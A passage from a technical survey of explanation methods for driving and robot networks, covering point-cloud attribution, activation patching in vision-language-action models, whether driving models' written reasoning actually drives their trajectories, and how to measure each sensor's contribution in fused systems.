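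The classifier is a PointNet that divides space into 7 by 7 by 7 cells. It takes the maximum of each channel within each cell, then averages over the cells, so the analyst can trace a channel back to a place. The original channels usually mix several patterns. After training, the program therefore looks for a rotation $U$ of the channels that makes single channels dominate the cells where they are strongest. It also rotates the classifier's weights $W$, so the class scores stay exactly the same:

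$$(WU^{\top})(Uz) = Wz$$

For each important channel, the explanation shows the cell with the highest value and the training objects with the highest values in that channel.

The rotation does not reduce accuracy, but the cells can. Replacing PointNet's usual pooling with cells raised accuracy on two collections of splats, from 86.5% to 89.9% and from 86.9% to 88.0%, but lowered it on a third, from 87.3% to 81.8%. The classifier reached 94.4% on plain points with surface directions from the CAD collection ShapeNet Core. On the same data, the rotation raised the average "purity" of the channels from 13.0% to 22.5%, where 100% would mean that each channel is the only one active in its strongest cell. Even after the rotation, a channel is far from representing one part.

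The evidence that the highlighted cells matter is also modest. Removing the five most active cells lowered accuracy by 6.8%, 6.1% and 1.5% on three datasets, but the experiment did not compare this with removing randomly chosen cells.

In a study, 51 participants preferred XSPLAIN in 48% of choices, a Shapley method in 33% and LIME in 18%. The preference was statistically significant for two of the three objects. The participants' confidence in the classification, averaged over all three objects, didn't differ significantly between the methods.

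The method's training also poses a problem for road use. It penalizes strong activations in cells with few points, because in splats these are often reconstruction errors, but on a road such a cell may contain a distant pedestrian.

### The smallest set of regions that keeps the label

A program can look for a few regions that are enough by themselves to produce the label, instead of scoring every region. In the four-point example, suppose the label "pedestrian" requires a score of at least 2.3. Head, elbow and hand score 2.40, and shoulder, elbow and hand score 2.38, but no two points are enough. The two sets show directly that the head and the shoulder can replace each other.

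Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, search for such sets in clouds that they divide into 16 or 40 regions by position and curvature. For a set $C$, the program keeps the regions in $C$ and replaces every other region with a random patch from the training clouds, scaled and moved into place. The set is sufficient if

$$\Pr[f(\tilde P_C) = y] \ge \tau$$

where $\tilde P_C$ is the altered cloud, $y$ the original label and $\tau$ a threshold, here 0.85. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient.

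A solver for logical constraints proposes a set of regions, and the program tests the set on up to 500 altered clouds. If the set fails, the program rules out the set and all its subsets. If it passes, the program then looks only for smaller sets.

The table shows the average share of altered clouds that kept their label. The baseline is the best of four methods that express explanations as rules. PointMLP is a newer classifier than PointNet.

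| Dataset and classifier | MiSS | Best rule-based method | Seconds per explanation with MiSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | 87.0% | 65.8% | 39 |
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 90.2% | 84.8% | 20 |
| ShapeNet, PointMLP | 95.0% | 94.8% | 36 |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 97.2% | 96.1% | 21 |

MiSS has a clear advantage only on ModelNet40. MiSS tests the share during its search, so it should do well on that measure. Stopping at the first sufficient set gave almost the same shares in 4 to 23 seconds.

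Unlike the heatmap methods, MiSS offers a guarantee, but a narrow one. A statistical test supports the claim that the label survives at least 85% of replacements, for one cloud, one division into regions and one collection of replacement patches. If the test is still inconclusive after 500 altered clouds, the program compares the share that kept the label with the 85% threshold. It also tests many sets, and each test can be wrong, so a set just below the threshold may pass by luck.

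The guarantee that no smaller set is sufficient also depends on the search finishing, and the experiments limited it to 60 seconds. The guarantee assumes, too, that adding a region to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Real networks can violate this assumption. For example, if a tap counts against the label "bathtub", adding it to a sufficient set could change the label. Xing and Lagniez state that the result is neither causal evidence nor a safety certificate. Even a completed search returns only one main explanation, so in the four-point example an engineer might see the set with the head and never learn about the shoulder.

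### From CAD models to road scans

All these scores come from single objects already separated from their surroundings. In ModelNet40, the points cover the whole surface evenly, including the back, and a typical input has 1,024 of them. A scanner on a vehicle measures only the side facing it, and other objects may hide part of that side. KITTI, a standard driving dataset, was recorded with a rotating scanner that measured more than a million points a second, yet a distant object may have only a few points.

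Meyer and Reitmann found that classifiers trained on clean CAD models lost much of their accuracy on simulated LiDAR scans of the same kinds of object. If a classifier doesn't transfer to LiDAR scans, there is little reason to expect its explanations to transfer. For example, the finding that PointNet relies on a figure's sword in ModelNet40 doesn't show what a detector trained on street scenes relies on.

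A detector also has to find the objects it labels. According to Schinagl and colleagues, gradients are hard to use with detectors because some of them sort the points into cells in a step that has no usable gradient. Their method, OccAM, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It works like D-RISE, but deletes all the points in randomly chosen 20-centimetre cubes instead of hiding parts of an image. OccAM randomly rotates and shifts the grid of cubes in each of 3,000 runs. A new detection counts only if it has the same class as the original one and overlaps its box. Its similarity to the original is the product of its confidence and the agreement in position, size and direction. A point's score is the average similarity over the runs that kept the point.

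In symbols, with $S_i$ for the similarity in run $i$ and $\omega_{ij} = 1$ if point $j$ was present,

$$\psi_j = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,\omega_{ij}}{\sum_i \omega_{ij}}$$

As with D-RISE, irrelevant points don't score zero, so only differences between points' scores are meaningful. One scan took about 50 seconds with the PointPillars detector.

On KITTI, Schinagl and colleagues found that the most important points on pedestrians were on the head and shoulders for every detector they compared. On cars, PointPillars relied heavily on number plates, which reflect laser light strongly. This reliance also explained one of its errors, in which it labelled a trailer with a number plate as a car. When the researchers trained PointPillars without the intensity of the returning light, it relied more on the edges of cars, which is stronger evidence that it had been using the plates' reflectivity than the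 maps alone.

They also found detections in boxes that contained no points, and the maps for these boxes highlighted the ground around gaps in the scan. In a separate test, they deleted all the points inside the boxes of detected objects, and the average confidence stayed above zero. So these detectors partly use an object's surroundings, probably including its laser shadow. If an engineer deletes the pedestrian's 14 points and still gets a detection, that doesn't mean the detector ignores the pedestrian's body.

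### Distance and sparsity

A car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one at 50 metres. If the program deletes the same share of cubes everywhere, the detector may find the near car in almost every run and the distant one in almost none, and neither result shows which points matter. OccAM therefore keeps each cube with a probability that rises with its distance from the scanner, set to 0.15 at 25 metres. The average similarity then stays almost constant with distance, and one set of runs works for all objects in the scan. However, near objects lose a larger share of their cubes than distant ones, so the scores of a near pedestrian and a distant one still aren't directly comparable.

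The adjustment accounts for distance but not for how much of an object is hidden. Suppose the shuttle's pedestrian is 25 metres away and her 14 points fall in six cubes. If each cube is kept with a probability of 0.15, all six disappear in $0.85^6$, or 38%, of the runs, and on average fewer than one remains. The detector would rarely find her, and her map would be mostly noise. Raising the probability to 0.3, as Schinagl and colleagues did for the empty boxes, reduces the share of runs with none of her points to 12%.

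If the detector misses the pedestrian in the original scan, the analyst can draw a box by hand and use the detector's low-confidence candidates, as in D-RISE. But OccAM gives a candidate labelled "cyclist" a similarity of zero, however well its box fits the pedestrian.

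## Text as an input and text as an explanation

The shuttle's network also receives the instruction "stop at the crossing", and it may write a sentence of its own, such as "Braking because a pedestrian is about to cross". An engineer wants to know how much the instruction changed the decision, and whether the sentence truly explains that decision. The second question needs different tests, because a sentence can be fluent and sensible but misdescribe how the network made the decision.

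### Scoring words and phrases

Token attribution gives each token in the text a score, using the same methods as for pixels. If the network splits "crossing" into "cross" and "ing", the analyst usually reports one score for the whole word.

Deleting a word from an instruction can change its meaning and still leave a fluent sentence, whereas covering part of an image leaves the same scene with a hole in it. Without "not", "do not stop at the crossing" becomes an order to stop. Without "left", "turn left at the crossing" no longer gives a direction, so the shuttle may turn right. If the road only allows a left turn, deleting "left" changes nothing and the word gets an importance score of zero, although the network might have reacted strongly to "right". Replacing a word with its opposite is therefore a separate test from deleting it.

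Suppose the shuttle's braking score is 0.3 without an instruction, 0.9 with "stop", 0.3 with only "not", and 0.1 with "not stop".

| Method | "not" | "stop" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Shapley values | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| One score for the phrase "not stop" | – | – | −0.2 |

The Shapley value of "stop" is positive because the word raises the braking score when it is added before "not". But deleting "stop" from this sentence would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.3, so an engineer would be wrong to conclude from the positive value that the word made the shuttle brake harder.

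Infidelity detects such errors. Sarpong and Commey describe it as the average squared difference between the change that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. If the analyst deletes both words, occlusion predicts a change of −1.0, but the true change is −0.2. The Shapley values are correct for this deletion but wrong for both single deletions. The phrase score is correct for the deletion it describes, and it doesn't divide a joint effect between two words. Scoring every phrase also takes little computation, since a 20-word instruction contains only 210 phrases of consecutive words.

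Token attributions and heatmaps do not show how the words and the image work together. For example, the instruction "Stop at the crossing" may affect the network's decision only when the camera shows a crossing. Agarwal argues in *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems* that these methods are therefore insufficient for networks with several kinds of input.

### What robots do with corrupted instructions

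A vision-language-action model takes images and text and outputs the movements of a robot or vehicle. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined two such models for robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both, a vision-language model turns the camera images and the instruction into internal numbers. A second module, the action expert, uses those numbers to turn random noise into a short sequence of movements.

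The experiment used 10,000 steps sampled from 378 recorded demonstrations of ten tasks in LIBERO, a standard robot benchmark. It changed the instruction but kept the images and the robot's state the same.

| Corruption | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "put" becomes "place" |
| More abstract word | "apple" becomes "fruit" |
| Reversed direction | "the left plate" becomes "the right plate" |
| Object absent from the scene | "mug" becomes "violin" |
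| Empty text | The instruction disappears |

To find out where in the action expert the instruction matters, they used activation patching:

1. Run the model with the original instruction and store the activations, the numbers that each layer computes.
2. Run it with the corrupted instruction and measure the error $M$, the squared difference between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one.
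3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the activations $a_\ell$ of one layer $\ell$ with the stored ones, and measure the error again.

The effect of the layer is the difference between the two errors:

$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) = M\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\big) - M\big(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

A large effect means that the layer carries information from the instruction that changes the movement. Each layer and position needs its own run, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used a cheaper approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the change in the activations by the gradient of the error in the corrupted run:

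$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) = \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} M$$

Attribution patching needs only two forward runs and one backward run to cover all layers. It assumes that the error changes linearly with the activation. For example, if $M = 1 - a^2$ and the activation $a$ is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, patching gives an effect of −1. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives an effect of 0.

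π0.5 and GR00T both reacted weakly to synonyms, abstract words and absent objects. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. Both models reacted strongly to empty text and most strongly to reversed directions. Reversed directions had the strongest effect in early layers, mainly layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T. Changed verbs affected π0.5 slightly more than changed nouns did, while GR00T was more sensitive to nouns.

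In GR00T, reversed directions changed the movements a lot but left the overall pattern of activations almost the same. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect this is because "left" and "right" occur in similar contexts and have similar embeddings. If so, a monitor that looks for unusual activations could easily miss a reversed direction.

The approximation was reliable only for GR00T. On the layers tested, its correlation with activation patching was 0.946 for GR00T but 0.089 for π0.5, so the detailed layer map for π0.5 is weak evidence. The sizes of the effects are safer to rely on than their signs, which are hard to interpret. By the formula, a negative effect means that the corruption increased the error, yet the paper explains negative effects in late layers as cases in which the corruption may have reduced it.

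The study shows that an instruction influences the movement, but not that the model understands it. Wulff and Cangelosi compare every prediction with the original demonstration, so when "left plate" becomes "right plate", a correct movement and a mistaken one can both differ from the demonstration. The weak reaction to absent objects doesn't prove robustness either. If a robot still reaches for the mug when its instruction mentions a violin, it has probably inferred the task from the image, which is easy with ten tasks and short, formulaic instructions. To test understanding, an engineer has to let the robot act on the changed instruction and check whether it does the right thing.

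### Sentences beside the action and reasoning before it

A written explanation can come from a separate text generator that describes the driving model's decision afterwards or in parallel. Alternatively, the driving model can write out its reasoning first and then plan a trajectory with that text available.

*Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Zarghani, Ebrahimi and Malekesfandiari, 2025) uses a parallel generator. Its network combines features from video, vehicle sensors and text, then passes the combined features to a classifier that chooses an action and to a language model that writes a sentence explaining it. The sentences scored 0.75 on BLEU-4, which measures shared word sequences with a human-written reference, and fifty people rated their relevance at 4.7 out of 5. Neither figure measures faithfulness. The classifier doesn't receive the sentence, so the sentence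 can't have influenced the action, and it describes the real grounds for the action only if the generator happens to use the same features as the classifier. The text input can also contain the reason, as in "Slow down due to pedestrian crossing", so the generator may just be repeating it.

The human-written references also have limits. In BDD-X, a widely used collection with about 26,000 annotations, crowd workers watched videos and explained another driver's actions. For *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 35 experienced drivers to explain 2,050 events from their own driving on public roads in Brisbane, some while driving and others afterwards while watching a replay. The explanations given afterwards had a median length of 19 words, against 13 for those given while driving. Annotators marked which parts of each explanation described what the driver noticed, what it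 meant for their driving and what they expected to happen next.

Such data can teach a network what a driver would find worth mentioning. But a network trained on a driver's reasons for braking learns to write those reasons, which may not be what causes the network itself to brake.

Reasoning that comes before an action can influence it. NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models write a short "chain of causation", such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking", and then output a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. The developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs during training, to make the reasoning consistent with the driving, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). But the module that plans the trajectory reads the vision-language model's stored results for the camera images and the prompt as well as the reasoning, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026).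 It can therefore plan from the images without using the text.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the trajectory changes

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models while keeping the images the same. Any change of wording can affect a network's output, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The table gives the average distance in metres between the original and new trajectories after this subtraction. The last column gives the distance when they blanked the cameras, without any subtraction.

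| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |

AutoVLA responded more to losing its text than to having the text's meaning reversed. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning, but its largest response was only 19.46% of its response to blank cameras. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak. Blanking the cameras is a demanding standard of comparison, though, because moving over slightly within a lane may take less than a metre, so a response of 0.64 metres could be most of such a manoeuvre.

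In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result for Alpamayo 1.5 in the driving simulator CARLA. On an empty road, they replaced its reasoning with text about a car in the way. After 5.9 seconds, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than without the replacement. With text about a pedestrian, the difference was 14.9 metres. When they put the model's own text back through the same procedure, its predicted trajectory stayed exactly the same, so the procedure didn't cause the differences. Alpamayo had not trained on CARLA's artificial images and may have relied on the text more than usual, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these differences as upper bounds.

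They also found that text affects ORION's plans regardless of what the text means. One passage of reasoning that had preceded braking shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo on unusual scenes such as road closures and accidents. Hiding the reasoning from the module that plans the trajectory slightly reduced the average error, from 3.30 to 2.95 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 2.51 to 2.44 metres for the newer Alpamayo 2. Even nonsensical reasoning did only moderate harm.

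These results are compatible. False text can change the trajectory that Alpamayo 1.5 plans, but without any text the model plans much the same trajectory from the images. Its reasoning may therefore add little to its decisions in ordinary driving. An engineer who tests the model only by injecting false text would overestimate how much it normally relies on its reasoning.

The stated and executed manoeuvres also often disagree. Wagner and colleagues compared four steering and acceleration actions in each scene. All four matched in only 16% of scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 14% for Alpamayo 2. Requiring all four to match is strict, and single actions matched 61% and 56% of the time. Manalu and colleagues looked only at scenes in which the text announced a move to the left or right. Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the stated side in 71 of these 155 scenes.

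That count, which is no better than a coin toss, probably exaggerates the problem because it uses the side on which the trajectory ends. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, accounting for the road's shape. They first set aside 50 rationales that were unsafe, illogical or, in most cases, unsupported by the camera images. The trajectory followed 74 of the remaining 100 rationales.

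### Why a readable rationale need not be faithful

The case for trusting written reasoning can be set out as an argument:

1. The model writes its reasoning before it outputs a trajectory.
2. The reasoning is readable and fits the scene.
3. The trajectory matches the reasoning.
4. If a trajectory matches reasoning that came before it, the reasoning produced the trajectory.
5. Therefore the reasoning is a faithful explanation of the trajectory.

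The models above satisfy the first premise. The second and third are often false, as the hand-checked outputs show, but an engineer can test them scene by scene and keep only the cases that pass. The argument fails at the fourth premise, because the images can cause both the text and the trajectory. For example, when the camera shows a pedestrian, one part of the network can write "slow down for the pedestrian" and another can plan to slow down, without either using the other's output.

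AutoVLA is a real example. On one dataset, its text included a move to the left or right in 202 scenes, and its trajectory went that way in 187 of them. Yet negating the decision in the text changed its trajectories on that dataset by only 0.016 metres more than a paraphrase did. Similarly, ORION's text and actions agreed best in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, although scrambled words worked as well as real reasoning.

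Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state what a faithful rationale would require. In simplified form, with $o$ for the observation, $z$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the action, overwriting the reasoning with any other text $z'$ must give

$$p\big(a \mid do(z = z'),\, o\big) = p\big(a \mid z'\big)$$

The left side is the probability of an action after somebody overwrites the text while the cameras show the same scene. The right side contains no $o$, so the scene can influence the action only through the text. They sketch a proof that every policy satisfying this condition produces consistent text and actions, but that the converse is false, because a consistent policy can compute its actions without using the text.

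The condition is too strict for a vehicle if taken literally. "Stop for the pedestrian" doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian is or where the kerb is, so the planner also needs the images. A fairer requirement is that the text determines the manoeuvre and the images supply the details.

A developer can build a system so that its text determines its trajectory. Wagner and colleagues extracted the stated actions from the text and used a simple model of vehicle motion to turn them into a trajectory. This improved planning for eight of the ten models they tested but worsened it for both Alpamayo models. Even when the text explains the trajectory in this way, the reason the network wrote "the road is clear" remains unexplained.

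### What the text is still good for

Defenders of written reasoning can reply that passengers and investigators don't need a full account of the network's computation. A passenger who asks why the shuttle stopped mostly wants to know whether there was a good reason to stop. "There's a pedestrian behind the van" answers that if it is true, even if the sentence had no effect on the brakes. This is a good reply, but it depends on the explanation being true. In the sample that Yu and colleagues checked, 43 of 150 rationales made claims about the scene that the camera images didn't support.

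A mismatch between the text and the trajectory can also serve as a warning signal. Among the 100 rationales that passed their checks, the trajectory was unsafe in 7 of the 26 cases where it departed from the text (27%) and in 2 of the 74 where it followed the text (3%). Even a monitor that identified every mismatch correctly would therefore have missed two of the nine unsafe trajectories, and 19 of its 26 alarms would have concerned safe ones.

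Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, found a similar signal when they added noise, fog or brightness changes to the camera images of Alpamayo-R1. When the explanation changed, the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far from the original as when the explanation stayed the same. The reported deviations are 21.8 and 4.1 metres, but their formula combines all 64 points of a trajectory, so the typical deviations per point are about 2.7 and 0.5 metres. A monitor can use this correlation even if bad images disturb the text and the trajectory separately.

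Such a monitor has to compare meanings carefully. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" scored above 0.85 on a standard measure of text similarity, although only the first mentions a car ahead.

An accident investigator can use the recorded text to decide what to check first, but the text alone doesn't establish the cause. If the shuttle hit the pedestrian and its log reads "the road is clear", she should first check whether the network registered the pedestrian at all. If the log reads "slow down for the pedestrian", she should look at why the trajectory didn't follow. She can then rerun the same version of the network on the recorded inputs, once with the sentence rewritten and once with the original sentence but the pedestrian covered in the image, and see which change affects the braking.

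## Several sensors at once: how much each contributed

Before it labels the pedestrian, the shuttle's network combines the camera image with the laser scan, a step called sensor fusion. An engineer may want to know how much the label depended on each sensor, for example to judge whether the shuttle would still detect the pedestrian if the camera lens were dirty. Scores for single pixels and laser points don't answer this, because they aren't on a common scale.

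### Early, middle and late fusion

Developers can combine the sensors' data at three stages. The table mostly follows Yeong, Panduru and Walsh (2025), in *Exploring the Unseen*.

| Stage | What the system combines | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Nearly raw measurements, such as pixels with laser distances added | Keeps fine detail | Needs heavy computation and exact alignment, and copes badly if one sensor fails |
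| Middle | Features, the numbers that a separate network computes from each sensor's data | Needs less computation | Still needs exact alignment, and loses whatever the features leave out |
| Late | Finished results, such as lists of detected objects | Developers can add a sensor without changing much else | Weak evidence from each sensor may disappear before the merge |

Late fusion is the easiest to explain, because an engineer can read each detector's result before the merge. But if the pedestrian's head and arm are too faint for the camera detector, and her 14 points are too few for the LiDAR detector, both miss her, even though the combined evidence might have been enough. Early and middle fusion can use that combined evidence, but they don't produce a separate result for each sensor.

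Many driving networks use middle fusion on a bird's-eye-view map, a grid that represents the surroundings from above. In SimpleBEV, for example, the camera branch extracts features from six images and places them on a grid of 200 by 200 cells with eight height levels. The radar or LiDAR data go onto the same grid, but they don't share a unit with the camera features. The network then combines features from neighbouring cells, and its later layers predict which cells contain a vehicle. Ideally, the pedestrian's pixels and laser points end up in the same cells. But a single camera image doesn't measure distance, so her image features can also end up in cells in front of or behind her.

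### Why the scores do not add up

The shuttle's image has about two million pixels, the pedestrian has 14 laser points, and the instruction has four words. Adding up the scores of each input's parts favours inputs with many parts, while averaging them favours inputs with few.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, show how much this matters. They computed Shapley values for networks that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, with video frames and words as the parts. For one network, InternVideo, on one set of questions, the shares were:

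| Share of the total | Video | Question | Answer choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the scores, added up | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Average size per frame or word | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The video is the least important input by one measure and the most important by the other. Both rankings are correct, since the sum describes the whole video and the average describes a single frame. But the average depends on how finely the analyst divides the input. If she cuts each frame into four tiles, the average score falls to roughly a quarter of what it was, even though the network uses the video in the same way.

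Adding up absolute scores has another flaw, because sampling errors never cancel. Suppose 1,000 image patches have no effect, but each estimate is off by 0.001 on average. The image then gets a total of 1.0, twice as much as a word with a real score of 0.5. Adding signed scores would cancel most of the errors, but it would also cancel real effects. If the pedestrian's head adds 0.4 and the van subtracts 0.4, the camera would seem to contribute nothing.

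Gradients for different sensors also have different units. For a pixel, the gradient is the change in score per step of brightness, and for a laser point it is the change in score per metre of movement. If the developers measured distance in centimetres and adjusted the network to match, the points' gradients would shrink to a hundredth of their size while every output stayed the same.

In *ReSPEC*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a small rover with a colour camera, an infrared camera, radar and a depth sensor. For each detected object, a program computes a gradient-based score for each sensor within the object's box, then combines the scores for the whole scene. A second program uses the combined scores, along with other signals, to choose each sensor's resolution and sampling rate. Compared with a simpler control rule, this reduced the load on the graphics processor by 29.3% and accuracy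 by 5.3%. If a sensor's gradients look small only because of its units, such a system might turn down a sensor it needs. The rover takes at least one reading a second from every sensor, so it can detect when a sensor it has turned down becomes useful again.

Integrated gradients avoids the mismatch in units between inputs by multiplying each gradient by the input's difference from a baseline. The comparison then depends on the baselines, and there is no reason to think that a black image, an empty scan and a blank instruction each remove the same amount of information.

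### One score per sensor

The problem of counts disappears if the analyst treats each sensor as a single part. With a camera $C$ and a LiDAR $L$, she needs only four runs: with both, with each alone, and with neither. The Shapley value of the camera is then

$$\phi_C = \tfrac12\big[v(C) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(CL) - v(L)\big]$$

where $v$ is the score for "pedestrian" with the listed sensors present. Suppose that one network needs both sensors to detect her, while another can detect her with either.

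| | Both sensors needed | Either sensor enough |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Camera alone | 0 | 0.9 |
| LiDAR alone | 0 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of each sensor** | **0.45** | **0.45** |
| **Interaction** | **+0.9** | **−0.9** |

As with the pedestrian's head and arm earlier, the equal shares hide whether losing one means missing her or changes nothing. The interaction shows the difference:

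$$I = v(CL) - v(C) - v(L) + v(\varnothing)$$

It is positive if the sensors achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. Some papers divide it by two, including *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), which combines tissue images with genetic data from brain tumours. By that convention, the values in the table would be +0.45 and −0.45.

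A negative interaction can mean that two inputs conflict or that they are redundant, according to *MultiSHAP* (2025), which computes interactions between image patches and words. The advertisement on the side of a bus is a case of conflict. Suppose the "pedestrian" score for the picture of people is 0.9 with the camera alone, 0 with the LiDAR alone, because it measures a flat surface, and 0.1 with both. The interaction is −0.8, almost the same as for two redundant sensors. The Shapley values do differ here, at 0.5 for the camera and −0.4 for the LiDAR.

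The interaction also depends on which number the analyst explains. The glioma study uses the logarithm of the risk, because converting it to the risk itself creates interactions that the network didn't learn. Converting a raw score to a probability has the same effect. If the raw score for "pedestrian" against "no pedestrian" is −2 without either sensor and each sensor adds 4, the interaction in the raw score is zero. The probabilities are 0.12 with neither sensor, 0.88 with one and almost 1 with both, so their interaction is −0.64. The probability seems the better choice for judging whether the shuttle can safely lose a sensor, because the detector compares it with a threshold.

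Some studies measure how useful a sensor is over a whole dataset, which doesn't explain why the network labelled a particular pedestrian as it did. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), researchers typically define $v$ as predictive performance, such as accuracy. An average can also hide differences between objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and Yuan (2026) found that traffic cones were nearly six times as likely as trucks to be detected only by the camera.

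A sensor's contribution can also change while the vehicle or robot is moving. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, studied a robot arm that uses two cameras, readings of its own position and a written instruction. They divided each task into phases and treated each input in each phase as a separate part. The value $v$ was the robot's chance of completing the task when they reran it with some parts replaced. In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next.

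They also looked at pairs of inputs with a negative interaction, meaning that one input adds more when the other is missing. When they replaced the earlier input of such a pair, the average contribution of the later one rose from 0.025 to 0.082. Choosing these pairs guarantees a rise, but its size shows that an input can look almost useless until another one fails.

For two sensors, the scores from the four runs are the best explanation. They show how well the network performs with each sensor alone and with that sensor removed. An engineer can calculate the Shapley values and the interaction from these four scores, but can't recover the scores from the Shapley values.

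### Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, split a trained network's output into one part per sensor. Their method, LMD, relies on the fact that a linear function of two inputs is a sum of a function of one and a function of the other. Networks aren't linear, mainly because of their activation functions and normalization layers, so LMD makes the network linear for one scene:

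1. It runs the network on the data from all sensors and stores the ratio $c$ of output to input for every activation. For the common function $\max(0, z)$, the ratio is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.
2. It replaces each activation function with multiplication by its stored ratio. It also fixes the scaling in the normalization layers and keeps their constants separate.
3. It sends each sensor's data through this frozen network separately, with the others set to zero, and does the same with the constants.

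For a single neuron with weights $w_C$ and $w_L$ and a constant $b$, the output becomes

$$\max(0,\; w_Cx_C + w_Lx_L + b) \;=\; c\,w_Cx_C \;+\; c\,w_Lx_L \;+\; c\,b$$

The next layer receives the sum of these three parts and processes each part separately in the same way. The parts therefore stay separate to the end of the network, where the camera part, the LiDAR part and the leftover "bias" part add up to exactly the original output.

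The method takes two runs, however many sensors there are. On the bird's-eye-view map, it produces a separate picture of detected vehicles for each sensor. In one scene, a vehicle was clearly visible in the radar picture but faint in the camera picture.

For example, suppose the two networks in the table above receive evidence of strength $C$ from the camera and $L$ from the LiDAR, both equal to 1. The network that needs both sensors could compute $0.9\max(0, C+L-1)$. Its activation has a ratio of 1, so the camera and the LiDAR each get 0.9 and the bias gets −0.9. The network that needs only one sensor could compute $0.9 - 0.9\max(0, 1-C-L)$. Its activation has a ratio of 0, so both sensors get 0 and the bias gets the full 0.9.

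LMD therefore distinguishes the two networks, but the Shapley values don't. For the second network, however, the pictures for both sensors would be blank at the pedestrian's position, even though the shuttle would fail to detect her if both sensors failed. Gradients have the same known weakness, and LMD shares it because, in a network with only convolutions and activations of this kind, a sensor's part equals the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its gradient.

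### The replacement test

Park and colleagues tested LMD on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. They replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene and measured how strongly each part of the output correlated with its original version. Only the part for the replaced sensor should change.

| Sensors in the network | Replaced sensor | Correlation of its own part | Correlation of the untouched part |
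|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera | Radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Radar and camera | Camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| LiDAR and camera | LiDAR | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| LiDAR and camera | Camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The 1.00 follows from how they built the test. They froze the network on the original scene and used that frozen version again after the replacement. The camera part is then a fixed linear function of the camera data alone, so changing the radar data can't affect it. The result confirms that the program works as intended, but it would have been the same however the network used its sensors.

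A harder test would freeze the network again after the replacement. In the network that needs both sensors, replacing the LiDAR scan with one of an empty street lowers $L$ to 0. The neuron's input is no longer positive, so its ratio falls to 0 and the camera part drops from 0.9 to 0, although the image has not changed.

The low correlations for the replaced sensors are more informative because they show that constants don't dominate a sensor's part. When Park and colleagues divided the constants of some normalization layers equally among the parts, the correlation for the replaced radar rose to 0.50.

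They also ran the test on Shapley values for whole sensors. The correlation for the untouched sensor rose from 0.67–0.72 to 0.88–0.96 when they combined the two methods by using Shapley values to divide the bias. They count the higher figures as better separation. But if the network needs both sensors, the camera's contribution depends on the LiDAR, and the camera's Shapley value correctly falls from 0.45 to 0 when the LiDAR scan shows an empty street. Methods that keep the sensors separate therefore score higher on the test even when the network uses the sensors together.

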